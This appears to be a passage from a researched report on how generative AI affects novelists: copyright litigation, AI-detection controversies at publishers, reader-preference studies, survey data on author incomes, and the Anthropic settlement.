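Chhabria asked whether AI books compete in the same markets as human-written ones, how that affects sales, and whether the effect is likely to grow. Chakrabarty and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, quote these questions and present their study as an answer. The study answers the first question convincingly, since both kinds of novel sell in the same genres and reach the same ranks. On the second, it shows a decline consistent with dilution but doesn't isolate the cause. The answer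 to the third depends on the second, although AI novels' share of sales was still rising when the data ended.

Even firm proof of a market-wide loss might not win an author's case. According to the study, competition from AI novels harms an author in the legal sense only if the model was trained on that author's books. The researchers also don't know which model wrote which novel. An author who sued Meta would probably have to connect lost sales to Meta's model, but the competing books may well have come from ChatGPT or Claude.

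Courts have done little since then to resolve the disagreement. The R Street Institute describes the first federal appeals decision on AI training, in which the Third Circuit ruled in 2026 against the legal search company Ross. Ross had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train its own search engine, and the court held that this was not fair use. Because Ross was building a direct rival to Westlaw, the case is closer to substitution. It gives authors only limited help with arguments about thousands of novels that compete with theirs without copying them.

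Anthropic's dispute with music publishers over song lyrics is closer to the novelists' situation, but the judge's comments have been mixed. On 21 October 2026, the judge seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

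A federal court in New York is considering the same defence in the consolidated cases against OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, has filed a brief there arguing that OpenAI can't rely on either of the California decisions and that the law recognises the market harm. Authors have not yet won any of these cases by arguing dilution. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in the case before Alsup was over its use of pirated copies.

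## Novels from established publishers: quality, reputation and the rules against machine text

Anyone can upload a novel to Amazon, but established publishers choose which novels to release, then promote them and get them into shops. The authors they choose might be safer from language models because their novels may be better than a model's, because readers may want a book by a particular person, or because publishers may refuse machine text however good it is. In 2026 several publishers had to deal with novels suspected of containing such text, and they didn't all respond the same way.

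### Shy Girl and Daggermouth

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette released it in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for 2026. Readers had complained for months about its odd metaphors and repetitive phrasing. According to FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing*, the founder of the AI detector Pangram tested the book and found 78% of it appeared to be AI-generated. In March 2026 The New York Times approached Hachette with its own evidence, and a day later Hachette cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one. The British edition had sold only about 1,800 print copies, according to sales data reported by Newswav.

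Ballard told the Times that her writing was original and that an acquaintance who edited the self-published version had used AI. Publishers Weekly (2026) reports that she hadn't known about it and was pursuing legal action. A detector estimates whether a model produced the wording, so it can't test her explanation of who used the model.

H.M. Wolfe's dystopian romance *Daggermouth* was also self-published before a large publisher bought it. Simon & Schuster released the hardcover on 28 July 2026. A day earlier, The Atlantic reported that Pangram classed about 60% of the book as AI text. That result came from the research behind the study of Amazon sales. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026), Wolfe denies the allegation, and The Atlantic conceded that it had "no definitive proof". Simon & Schuster stood by Wolfe.

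Timing may explain the different outcomes just as well as the evidence does. In *Book Publishing Doesn't Know What It Thinks About AI*, the publisher Brooke Warner points out that a book is very hard to stop once the copies are in the warehouse and the preorders have shipped. Hachette could still call off its American launch. Its author also acknowledged that an earlier version contained AI text, which Wolfe has not done.

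### What a detector score can establish

The computer scientist Mohit Iyyer told The Atlantic that an entirely human-written book would almost certainly not score 60%. That would be right if the detector's mistakes were independent, since chance errors would practically never cover most of a novel. But if an author's style resembles a model's, the detector could make the same mistake on page after page. The chance of a human-written book scoring that high then depends on how many authors write like that. Presumably few do, but we can't work out the number from the error rate for single passages.

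Pangram aims for one false alarm in 10,000 and reports one in 24,000 for its newest version, according to Foster (2026), in *An AI Detector Cost a Debut Novelist Her Agent*. Suppose that 5% of the manuscripts an agency receives are largely machine-written, and that the detector catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags one human manuscript in 10,000, the share of flagged manuscripts that people wrote is

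$$\frac{0.95\times0.0001}{0.95\times0.0001+0.05\times0.90}\approx0.002$$

or one in about 500. If it wrongly flags one in 100, the share is 17%, or about one in six. A high score is therefore a good reason to ask an author questions, but it isn't proof, and how good a reason it is depends on an error rate that nobody has established for unpublished novels.

Agents have acted on suspicions of AI use without proof. In November 2026 the agent Sara O'Keefe dropped Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose debut *Wild Horse Country* had already sold in several countries. Foster writes that one detector had flagged the book and two others had not. In a letter to colleagues, which the publishing newsletter writer Kathleen Schmidt reposted, O'Keefe acknowledged that Mertens had supplied eleven drafts and a notebook of plans. Mertens denies using AI, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations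 she used AI to write book*.

Jerry Falade lost even more. Fourteen publishers had bid for his debut crime novel, and Macmillan's imprint Minotaur won with a reported $2.4 million for two books. The deal collapsed on 29 July 2026, when his agents said they could no longer authenticate how the manuscript had developed. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), Falade says the story and the voice are his own and that he has dated drafts, notes and messages to support this. The agency said parts of his account had changed, but nobody involved said a model had written the book.

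This kind of suspicion is likely to fall hardest on debut authors because, unlike established novelists, they can't point to books they published before ChatGPT existed. Warner also notes that Ballard, Wolfe and Falade are all writers of colour, and argues that without agreed rules, publishers' decisions will be uneven and biased.

### A blind test of short passages

The cases are evidence of how well models write only if the accusations are right. If they are, professional editors paid for machine text without noticing, and quality can't be much of a barrier. Experiments in which the researchers know who or what wrote each text are better evidence.

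Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the writers, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of what should happen.

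In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, one author at a time. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the model's passage.

| Judges and question | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
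|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Other readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| Other readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for the prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. The trained writers' odds ratio for quality was 0.13, which the paper describes as a roughly eightfold preference for human writing. But that ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the person's. With only two options, each of these is the inverse of the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. If *p* is the share of choices that went to the model,

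$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2}=0.13\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.27$$

The trained writers therefore chose the human passage 73% of the time, or less than three times as often as the model's.

Fine-tuning reversed their judgment. The other readers already slightly preferred the prompted models on quality, though they hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement score was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. In a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI passages.

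Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the trained writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include turning the raw text into a novel, which could easily cost more than the text itself.

The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A publisher that screens manuscripts with it will therefore mostly catch authors who used an ordinary chatbot, and a low score doesn't prove that a person wrote the book.

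Apart from the length of the passages, the experiment has an important limit as a test of novelists, because the human writers were imitating someone else and following an outline of the events. This tests prose style much more than invention. The comparison also left out the real authors' own passages, so a reader who prefers a model's imitation of Atwood to a student's might still prefer Atwood. But the models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

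### Whether a machine-written novel holds together

A novel can be well written on every page and still fail because the plot goes nowhere or a character forgets what happened in chapter three. Several studies from 2026 test longer stories, but none settles whether a model can write a good novel.

*Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) comes closest to testing novel-length text, with machine-written books averaging 49,000 words. Human judges gave the books more than 4 out of 5 for coherence and fluency, but they read only five sampled passages from each, and their agreement was low (0.17). Five passages give little basis for judging whether a book's ending follows from its beginning.

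*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to plan and write whole books. Its later chapters followed the plan less closely than the early ones, and very long outputs eventually fell into repetition from which the model couldn't recover. These weaknesses matter less to an author who generates one chapter at a time, corrects it and restates the plot in the prompt than they do in a system that writes a book in one go.

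*From Personas to Plot* (2026) tested stories of 20 and 100 pages, but it compared ways of generating them, not models with novelists. A language model did most of the marking, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgments. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) suggests that relying on automatic marking is risky for fiction. On EQ-Bench, an automatic benchmark, leading models scored 81 to 84, while groups of human stories scored 44 to 78. Most editors would be surprised to see the models ranked above the human stories, which included fiction from The New Yorker.

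*Spoiler Alert* proposes a different measure: how hard it is to forecast a story's ending as the story goes along. Late in the story, the *New Yorker* fiction scored 0.61 for unpredictability and the models' stories 0.22. The models tended to raise a question and answer it almost at once. The comparison favours the humans, since professional authors revise for months and the magazine publishes only the best, while the models wrote each story from a single prompt. But novels from established publishers also go through revision and selection.

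In the Amazon study, AI novels did best in crime and thrillers, the genres where weak suspense seems most likely to hurt sales. Perhaps authors plan the plots themselves and use the model to write the scenes, or perhaps readers of cheap thrillers don't mind guessing the ending.

None of these studies had people read whole novels by current models and by published novelists without knowing which was which. Until one does, it is reasonable to think that quality still protects the best novelists but protects competent genre novelists much less.

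### How readers respond to an AI label

Readers might avoid machine-written novels even if they can't tell them from human-written ones, because they want to know that a person wrote the book. Researchers test this by showing people the same text labeled as written by a person or by a machine, and the results for fiction are mixed.

*Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) reports a study in which people rated story synopses. When the researchers revealed who had written each synopsis, ratings of the AI ones fell and ratings of the human ones stayed about the same. When they told readers that a model had written all the synopses, although people had written half, readers found them harder to follow but more attractive. This suggests that readers penalise AI text most when they compare it directly with human work, as they would in a bookshop that labelled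 both.

*Know Your Author* (2026) found no significant difference between readers who were told a story was by "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", readers who were told it was by Claude, and readers who were given no author. Each participant read one of two stories by Claude, both about 200 words long. Because J. Taylor is an invented name with no reputation, the experiment tests whether readers prefer a human author to a model, but not how much they value an established author such as Margaret Atwood. Readers may also care more about who wrote a book they will spend a week reading than about who wrote 200 words.

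Neither study measured what people would pay. Suppose a reader values a novel at $12 if a person wrote it and at $9 if a model did. If both cost $10, the reader buys the human one. If the AI novel's price drops to $4, the reader gains $5 by buying it and only $2 by buying the human one, so the reader chooses the AI novel despite disliking the label. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that a low enough price could outweigh the effect of disclosure.

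Outside experiments, readers usually have no label telling them whether a book is AI-generated, so they have to guess. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4% contained accusations that the book was AI-generated. More than a third of those accusations concerned books about generative AI. In the other seven categories, about 25 of 826 reviews (3%) contained the accusation. All the books were non-fiction. Fans of romance and horror, who discuss their favourites at length online, may be much more suspicious.

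A book could keep a good rating even when reviewers suspected it was AI-generated. Half of the critical reviews of the most suspected title called it AI-generated, but it still averaged 4.1 stars. Reviewers could also be wrong. Some seemed to use "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing, while others pointed to better evidence, such as an author who didn't appear to exist.

### Why hiding AI use can pay

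Readers' dislike of AI text protects novelists only if readers know which books contain it. Amazon doesn't show shoppers what authors disclose about their use of AI, and established publishers give authors a strong reason not to disclose it.

Fortune (2026) published an essay by a memoirist who openly wrote a book with AI. The BookLife Prize, which Publishers Weekly runs, scored the book 9.5 out of 10, but agents and publishers "vanish" when they learn how the author wrote it. Warner's company, She Writes Press, asks authors about AI use when they submit a book, and some ignore the question or lie. She acknowledges that an author who admits using AI will probably not get published.

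Suppose a publisher would reject an author who admits using AI. Concealing it earns the author a $50,000 advance if nobody finds out, but exposure would cost $100,000 in lost work and reputation. Concealment then pays, on average, as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. More detection would raise that chance, but only for text that detectors can catch. Accepting some disclosed uses of AI would also discourage concealment, because authors could gain from being honest.

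The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) asks authors to be transparent, but also says that many fear being wrongly accused. An author who used a chatbot to check for plot holes may reasonably worry that disclosing this will sound like admitting the chatbot wrote the book.

### Originality clauses and copyright

Large publishers' contracts with novelists generally have no detailed rule about AI and rely on an older requirement that the work be "original". According to FutureParty, every major publisher that The New York Times contacted requires this, largely for copyright reasons. Hachette also asks authors whether they use AI, according to a statement quoted in countercraft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*. Publishers Weekly reports that Penguin Random House trains its editors to agree on limits with each author. The originality requirement clearly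 excludes plagiarism, but it is much less clear whether it excludes a paragraph that a model suggested and the author rewrote.

Copyright gives publishers a financial reason to care whether a model wrote a novel. Under US law, as SmarterArticles explains, nobody can own the copyright in material that a machine generated without sufficient human authorship. Anyone can still sell such a novel, but they can't stop others from selling it too. A publisher that pays $2.4 million for two books is buying the exclusive right to print them and often hopes to profit from translations or a film. If a court decided that a model had written most of the text, a competitor could legally reprint the parts the model wrote.

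The lack of copyright in machine text matters much less to others who publish it. A self-publisher whose novels earn $500 each has little worth copying. A shop that generates 400 product descriptions makes its money from the products, and loses almost nothing if a rival copies the wording. The human authorship rule therefore gives novelists with publishers some protection that copywriters don't have. That protection is weaker against mixed work, because an author who writes the plot and rewrites a model's draft may have contributed enough to claim copyright in much of the result.

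Agents and prizes add further barriers, but they have no common standard either. The client agreements at O'Keefe's agency prohibit AI use. Falade's agents said they had checked with him about AI use while submitting the book to publishers. In October 2026 Thélyson Orélien's prize-winning novel *C'était ça ou mourir* dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, because of AI allegations and separate claims of plagiarism (Entangled Text, *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written*, 2026). His publisher, Boréal, ended the relationship after an outside analysis found signs of AI in the metadata of some files. Boréal said it couldn't establish exactly how he had used AI and might never know (Entangled Text, *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over*, 2026).

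The publishers that reject AI novels use AI for other writing. Hachette's guidance to authors says that it uses AI to "generate short marketing text or social media assets". Employees at three large American publishers told WIRED that their companies use it in marketing and communications, according to IBTimes UK's *Publishers Accused of Using AI Behind the Scenes as Authors Face Scrutiny* (2026). This allows an unusually direct comparison between contract writing and novels, because the same company, with access to the same models, uses them to write marketing text but cancels a book that seems to contain AI text. The reports don't give the number of copywriters who have lost work as a result.

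Publishing researcher Rachel Noorda told Publishers Weekly that limits on authors' use of AI tend to reflect "a market position rather than purely an ethical principle". Hachette's handling of *Shy Girl* fits this description, since it acted only after months of complaints from readers and a call from a newspaper. Journalist Jane Friedman similarly says in Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026) that publishers and agents are trying to work out at what point AI assistance would cost them more than they stand to make. Their answer will change if readers become less hostile or the books become more profitable.

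### Will novelists keep their place?

Established publishers probably have little to gain from machine-written novels, mainly because writers already send them far more manuscripts than they can publish. They spend money on finding the few books that will sell and on persuading people to read them. A living author helps sell books by giving interviews, meeting readers and writing the next book in the series. If a publisher expects a novel to earn a million dollars, saving $25,000 on the writing isn't worth much risk to the book's copyright or the publisher's reputation. A client who orders a $200 article has more reason to use a model, because the writer's fee is most of the cost.

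This argument is convincing for novelists whose names sell books but weaker for newcomers, because publishers increasingly look for them among self-published authors who already have readers. Publishing consultant Thad McIlroy notes in Publishers Weekly that online discussion and the accompanying sales are the main reason for a publisher to buy a self-published book. *Shy Girl* and *Daggermouth* both reached large publishers this way. If AI novels take more of the top places on Amazon, publishers will find more of them among the books they want to buy, and human authors will find it harder to get noticed there. Even publishers that refuse AI novels could then have fewer human-written successes to choose from.

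Readers can also bypass publishers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 English-language conversations with chatbots and found that people were generating a lot of fiction for themselves. This doesn't show that they bought fewer novels, and much of it may be closer to play than to reading. But copyright and originality clauses can't stop people from generating stories for their own amusement.

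The barriers around established publishing therefore look real but partly temporary. The copyright rule could last for decades. Detectors already fail to catch text from fine-tuned models, and prose quality no longer reliably distinguishes human writing from model writing. Readers' interest in particular authors will probably last longest, but it mostly protects authors who already have readers.

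### Little evidence on advances and debuts

If AI were already displacing novelists at large publishers, we would expect smaller advances, fewer debuts or shorter lists. No public data seem to track advances or debut novels at these companies from 2023 onwards, so we can't tell whether any of this has happened.

Title counts are only slightly better. The data firm Bowker, cited by FutureParty, counted 642,000 titles from traditional publishers and 3.5 million self-published titles in 2025. Self-published titles were up from 2.5 million a year earlier, but FutureParty gives no earlier figure for traditional publishers. The 642,000 also covers every kind of book, so the total could hold steady even if publishers replaced debut novels with other books.

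The disputed books are the only other hint. Fourteen publishers competed for Falade's debut in July 2026, so large publishers were still willing to pay a lot for a first novel by an unknown author. But such auctions are very rare, and this one is weak evidence about the ordinary debut, for which a publisher might pay a few thousand dollars or not bid.

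## What novelists earn, and how far they depend on other writing work

The Bookseller's *Write on* points out that publishers haven't released data on what they pay novelists, so most of the evidence on novelists' incomes comes from surveys of authors. In Britain those incomes were falling long before ChatGPT, so low earnings today don't by themselves show that language models are displacing novelists. Many novelists also depend on other income, which the surveys only partly separate from what their books earn.

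### British authors' earnings before ChatGPT

The longest record of earnings comes from four surveys funded by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects money for British writers from secondary uses of their work, such as photocopying. *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022) reports the latest survey. The table covers authors who spend at least half their working time writing.

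| Survey | Tax year | Median writing income | In 2021 pounds | Live wholly from writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2004/05 | £12,330 | £17,608 | 40% |
| 2014 | 2012/13 | £11,000 | £12,455 | 11.5% |
| 2018 | 2016/17 | £10,497 | £11,329 | 28% |
| 2022 | 2020/21 | £7,000 | £7,000 | 19% |

After inflation, the median fell by 60% in sixteen years. ChatGPT can't have caused the fall, since the last tax year in the table ended more than a year and a half before its release. The pandemic explains only part of the most recent drop. Thomas and colleagues also asked about 2019/20, which ended just as the first lockdown began, and the median for that year had already fallen to £8,207 in 2021 pounds. Nearly three-quarters of the drop since the 2018 survey had happened before Covid.

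The last column is much less reliable. Thomas and colleagues describe a decline from 40% to 28% to 19%, but they leave out the 2014 round, which a different team ran. Queen Mary University of London's *Report finds authors are increasingly on the bread line* gives 11.5% for that round. The share of authors living wholly from writing is unlikely to have more than doubled by 2018 while their median income fell. More likely, the teams measured it differently or reached different people, in which case the fall from 40% to 19% may also partly reflect who answered.

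The survey went to about 60,000 writers and drew 2,759 responses, or 4.6%, and the £7,000 figure is based on only 588 of those. The Bookseller says that most publishers its editor knows don't believe the figures, and that the Publishers Association puts payments to authors at a record of about £1 billion. The £7,000 and £1 billion figures are compatible, because the best-paid tenth of authors earned about 47% of all authors' income, so growth at the top can raise the total while the typical author earns less.

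The £7,000 median covers more than income from novels. It includes freelance and commissioned work as well as advances and royalties, so it could fall if authors lost magazine columns, even if they sold as many books as before. It also covers every kind of author, and adult fiction was the best-earning genre for only 32% of those who spent at least half their time writing.

### American book incomes were rising

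The Authors Guild, which represents writers in the United States, surveyed 5,699 published authors in 2023. Full-time authors had a median income of $10,000 from books and $20,000 from all their writing-related work in 2022. Among those who had published by 2018, median book income had risen from $9,997 to $12,000, a gain of 20% after inflation, according to Publishers Weekly. Established self-published authors did best, with their median more than doubling to $19,000. Part-time authors' book income fell by 4%.

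In a post updated in June 2026, the Authors Guild still describes authors' earnings as in steep decline, down roughly 42% since 2009. In 2019 it had already announced a 42% decline over a decade, so the figure probably leaves out the later recovery. The post also gives a reason for low earnings that is unrelated to AI. Only 19% of the print books and ebooks that regular readers had read in the previous month were new copies they had bought. Another 6% came through subscriptions and 29% from libraries.

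Neither series has a later round to compare with these figures. ALCS has funded a survey every four years since 2014, but no 2026 round seems to have appeared, and the Guild still describes the 2023 survey as its most recent. The Australian Society of Authors opened its annual survey in September 2026 (Gul, 2026, *Have your say*) but hasn't yet published the results.

Breed's *What the 2025 indie author income survey actually says* reports on a newer survey of self-publishers by Written Word Media. Of the 1,346 authors who responded, 44% earned $100 a month or less and 8% earned more than $10,000. The survey shows how unequal incomes were at one moment, with no earlier year for comparison. Nobody has yet published a comparison of the typical novelist's income before and after ChatGPT's release.

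### Half the income, or less

The Guild's medians for full-time authors, $10,000 from books and $20,000 in total, suggest that these authors earn about half their writing income from something other than books. But subtracting one median from the other doesn't always give the median income from other writing. Suppose one author earns $2,000 from books and $18,000 from other writing, a second earns $10,000 from books and nothing from other writing, and a third earns $15,000 from books and $5,000 from other writing. Their medians for books and total income match the Guild's, but their median income from other writing is $5,000, not $10,000.

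Many authors still depend on other work. Publishers Weekly reports that 56% of the Guild's respondents more than doubled their income through work such as journalism, events, editing, ghostwriting and teaching. One British author told Thomas and colleagues that "journalism keeps me afloat", and another said that copywriting seemed to be the only profitable kind of writing.

An author who earns $10,000 from books and $10,000 from other writing, and then loses 30% of the other writing, is left with $17,000. Total income has fallen by 15% with book sales unchanged:

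$$\frac{0.30\times10{,}000}{20{,}000}=0.15$$

A cut of that size is plausible for someone who found clients online, since writing posts on Upwork fell by 32% in 2025, but it shouldn't be applied to all of an author's supporting income. Among the British authors who spent at least half their time writing, 56% had earned money from lectures and 31% from teaching, and a language model can't replace a novelist booked to speak at a festival. If only $4,000 of the $10,000 came from copywriting and the rest stayed the same, a 30% fall in copywriting income would reduce the author's total income by 6% rather than 15%.

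Copywriting also seems to be the main source of income for few authors. Thomas and colleagues asked which kind of writing work earned the most. Of the 1,101 respondents who spent at least half their time writing, 656 said books (60%, though the survey report prints 50%). Another 6% chose "other", a category in which people mentioned copywriting and advertising along with translation, teaching and consultancy. Many authors may still have copywriting as a second source of income, and losing it would hurt those whose main source brings in only a few thousand pounds.

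### Literary novelists may not be the safest

The agents, editors and novelists in Collett's survey for the University of Cambridge thought AI threatened romance most, followed by thrillers, which 61% called "extremely threatened", and crime (60%). They thought it threatened literary fiction least. As a judgment about which books a model can imitate, this ranking fits the sales data from Amazon fairly well.

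It is less convincing as a judgment about whose income is at risk. In the Guild's survey, romance authors had the highest median book income, more than three times that of mystery and thriller writers and nine times that of literary novelists. Authors with publishers also relied far more on other writing work than self-published authors did. Literary novelists are therefore more likely to live on work other than novels, and that may be work clients now get from a language model.

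Suppose a romance author earns $16,000 from books and $4,000 from copywriting, and a literary novelist earns the reverse. If copywriting income falls by 30%, the romance author loses 6% of total income and the literary novelist loses 24%. If the romance author's book income also falls by 17%, as average launch revenue did for human-written self-published novels between 2023 and 2025, the romance author's combined loss is about 20%, still less than the literary novelist's. The example overstates the risk for many literary novelists, who teach instead of writing advertisements. But it shows that novelists can lose a large part of their income to language models even if no model could imitate their books.

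### What is behind the 39%

Collett's survey is the best evidence on whether this has happened. It collected anonymous responses from 258 published novelists and 74 people who work in fiction publishing between February and May 2025. Nine in ten of the novelists publish through publishing houses, and 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income.

The University of Cambridge cites the loss of other work that supports novel writing as one cause. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) cites competition from AI-generated books and from imitations that appear online under real authors' names. Some novelists also described bad reviews that seemed machine-written because they mixed up the characters. Neither source breaks down the 39% by cause.

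If 56% of British novelists have substantial income from other writing work, as in the Guild's survey, and 40% of those have lost some of it to AI, the share Bernoff found among freelance writers, then about 22% of all British novelists have lost such income (0.56 × 0.40 ≈ 0.22). That is a little over half of the 39%. The estimate is rough because both percentages come from American surveys of other people. It could be too high because the 56% includes teachers and speakers, who have probably lost less, or too low because it leaves out novelists with smaller amounts of freelance work.

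The timing also suggests that lost book sales were not yet the main problem. In the Amazon data, average revenue for human-written novels didn't fall until 2025. Collett's respondents answered in the first months of that year, and most of them don't self-publish. The Authors Guild's *Annual Report 2025* describes the AI books of 2023 and 2024 as mostly low-quality scams and knockoffs that took a few sales before Amazon removed them. A novelist who lost twenty sales to a knockoff also counts toward the 39%, so imitations could have affected a fair number of those novelists but probably caused little of the lost income.

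Novelists may also be wrong about the cause. Almost all of them (97%) felt "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels, which may lead them to blame it for a bad year. In IFOW's *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026), a participant at a policy roundtable described a survey of comics makers that reduced this problem by separating knowledge from suspicion. In that survey, 12% said they had lost work to AI and another 24% suspected it, usually in the freelance jobs that supported their comics. The total, 36%, is close to the novelists' 39%. If the split is the same among novelists, only about 13% of them know that AI has cost them income.

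### Losses, expectations and fears

News coverage tends to conflate what authors have lost, what they expect to lose and what they fear. An older survey by the Society of Authors, the main British writers' association, helps to distinguish them. The survey ran in January 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT's release. It received nearly 800 responses from the association's 12,500 members and some other authors, according to Theatrefullstop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing*. The table compares the results in European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) with Collett's.

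| Answer | Who | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have lost work to AI | Translators | January 2024 | 36% |
| Have lost work to AI | Illustrators | January 2024 | 26% |
| AI has reduced my income | Novelists | February–May 2025 | 39% |
| AI will reduce my future income | Fiction writers | January 2024 | 65% |
| AI will reduce my future income | Novelists | February–May 2025 | 85% |
| AI is likely to replace my work entirely | Novelists | February–May 2025 | 51% |

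The translators and illustrators who had lost work by January 2024 mostly work on commission, even when the result appears in another author's book. This is what one would expect if displacement began with clients using AI instead of hiring people. Eight percent of translators had also used generative AI because a publisher or client asked them to.

The expectations deserve less weight. Between the two surveys, the share of fiction writers who expected AI to lower their income rose from 65% to 85%, but the wording and the respondents differed, so some of that rise may not be a change of mind. Novelists are also not especially well placed to forecast how good language models will become or what readers will buy. Still, the answers show how common worry is, since at least 46% of Collett's novelists expected to lose income and hadn't yet noticed any loss.

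The 51% figure made the headline, but it is the weakest of the three as evidence about displacement. It has no date, so it could include both novelists who expect to be replaced next year and those who expect it in 2060. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way, so it is uncertain whether most novelists hold this view. Sales so far don't support the prediction either, since AI novels made up an eighth of early sales in the Amazon study, which is far short of replacement.

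### Whether poorer authors write fewer books

Losing supporting income could lead a novelist to write more or less. Suppose the author who lost $3,000 of copywriting had charged $50 an hour. The lost work leaves 60 hours free, enough for 18,000 words of a novel at 300 words an hour. But an author who can't do without the money may take a shop job at $20 an hour and work 150 hours to earn the same amount. That author would have 90 fewer hours for fiction than before, or 27,000 fewer words, about a third of an 80,000-word novel.

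No direct evidence shows which of these happens more often. In the ALCS surveys, authors who spend at least half their working time writing made up between 46% and 51% of respondents in every round, even as their real incomes fell by more than half. Thomas and colleagues had expected the share to fall steeply. Authors may be determined to keep writing books despite lower incomes. But the surveys don't cover people who have given up writing, so the share could stay at half while the profession shrinks. One respondent, who had written more than a hundred books, was about to start a job in insurance.

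Amazon's records are not enough to show how far novelists depend on other writing work. Reimers and Waldfogel found steady output among established authors in a handful of ebook categories, where authors probably depend less on freelance work than novelists with publishers do.

Losing freelance work to language models may change who writes novels before it changes how many are published. Among British authors who spend at least half their time writing, the median household income was £45,000, and the author's own writing earned only 16% of it. A novelist with a well-paid partner can lose copywriting work and keep writing novels, but one who lives alone on freelance fees may have to stop. Publishers already turn away most manuscripts, so they would easily find other novels to publish. Participants at the IFOW roundtable feared that only people who can support themselves would be left to make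 art. Thomas and colleagues heard the same worry from authors before ChatGPT existed, but losing freelance work would make the problem worse.

### Money from the Anthropic settlement

AI companies have also begun to pay some authors. The largest sum comes from Anthropic's $1.5 billion piracy settlement, worth about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (Anthropic Copyright Settlement website). The first instalment, in the week of 23 November, was $2,203.56 per book for nearly 450,000 books (Faisal, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, 2026). Anthropic's stock market listing that month gave it 30 days to pay the last $450 million (Entangled Text, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026).

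Self-published authors who own their rights keep the whole amount. For a book from a trade publisher, the default is an even split between author and publisher, so the author gets about $1,100 from the first instalment and about $1,500 in all. That total would cover half of the $3,000 annual loss in the earlier example. An author with four eligible books would recover two years of losses.

However, the settlement is a single payment, and it doesn't replace the continuing income that writers lose with their clients. It is also poorly targeted as compensation for displacement, because Anthropic is paying for having copied particular books. A bestselling author with twenty old titles can collect $30,000, while a debut novelist who has just lost a copywriting job gets nothing. The settlement also covers only a small fraction of the pirated copies, which the Authors Guild puts at about 7.5 million.

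### Licences could pay every year

Authors could earn regular income by licensing their books to AI companies for training. The Authors Guild works with Created by Humans, a platform where authors can opt in, negotiate terms and receive payment. The Guild says AI companies have reached dozens of licensing deals, but it doesn't say what a typical novelist earns from them. In *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*, Lloyd, Pan Macmillan's head of AI, called the novelists' reported losses "troubling" and also backed opt-in licences.

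Publishers Weekly reports that about 81% of the 13,574 members of Britain's ALCS who answered a survey would welcome a collective licence, in which one body sells permission on behalf of many authors. Such a licence would have to bring in a lot of money to replace much lost income. ALCS had 58,260 members in early 2022, so every £10 million a year, shared equally, would give each of them about £170, or 2.5% of the £7,000 median earnings.

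Whether AI companies will pay such sums depends largely on the courts. If training on a lawfully bought copy is fair use, a company can buy a novel once at retail price and has little reason to pay its author every year, except for extras such as clean files or permission to quote. If it isn't, authors can sell permission to train on their books. The Authors Guild's case against OpenAI and Microsoft may decide the question for many novelists, and the Guild didn't expect a ruling before late 2026 or early 2027.
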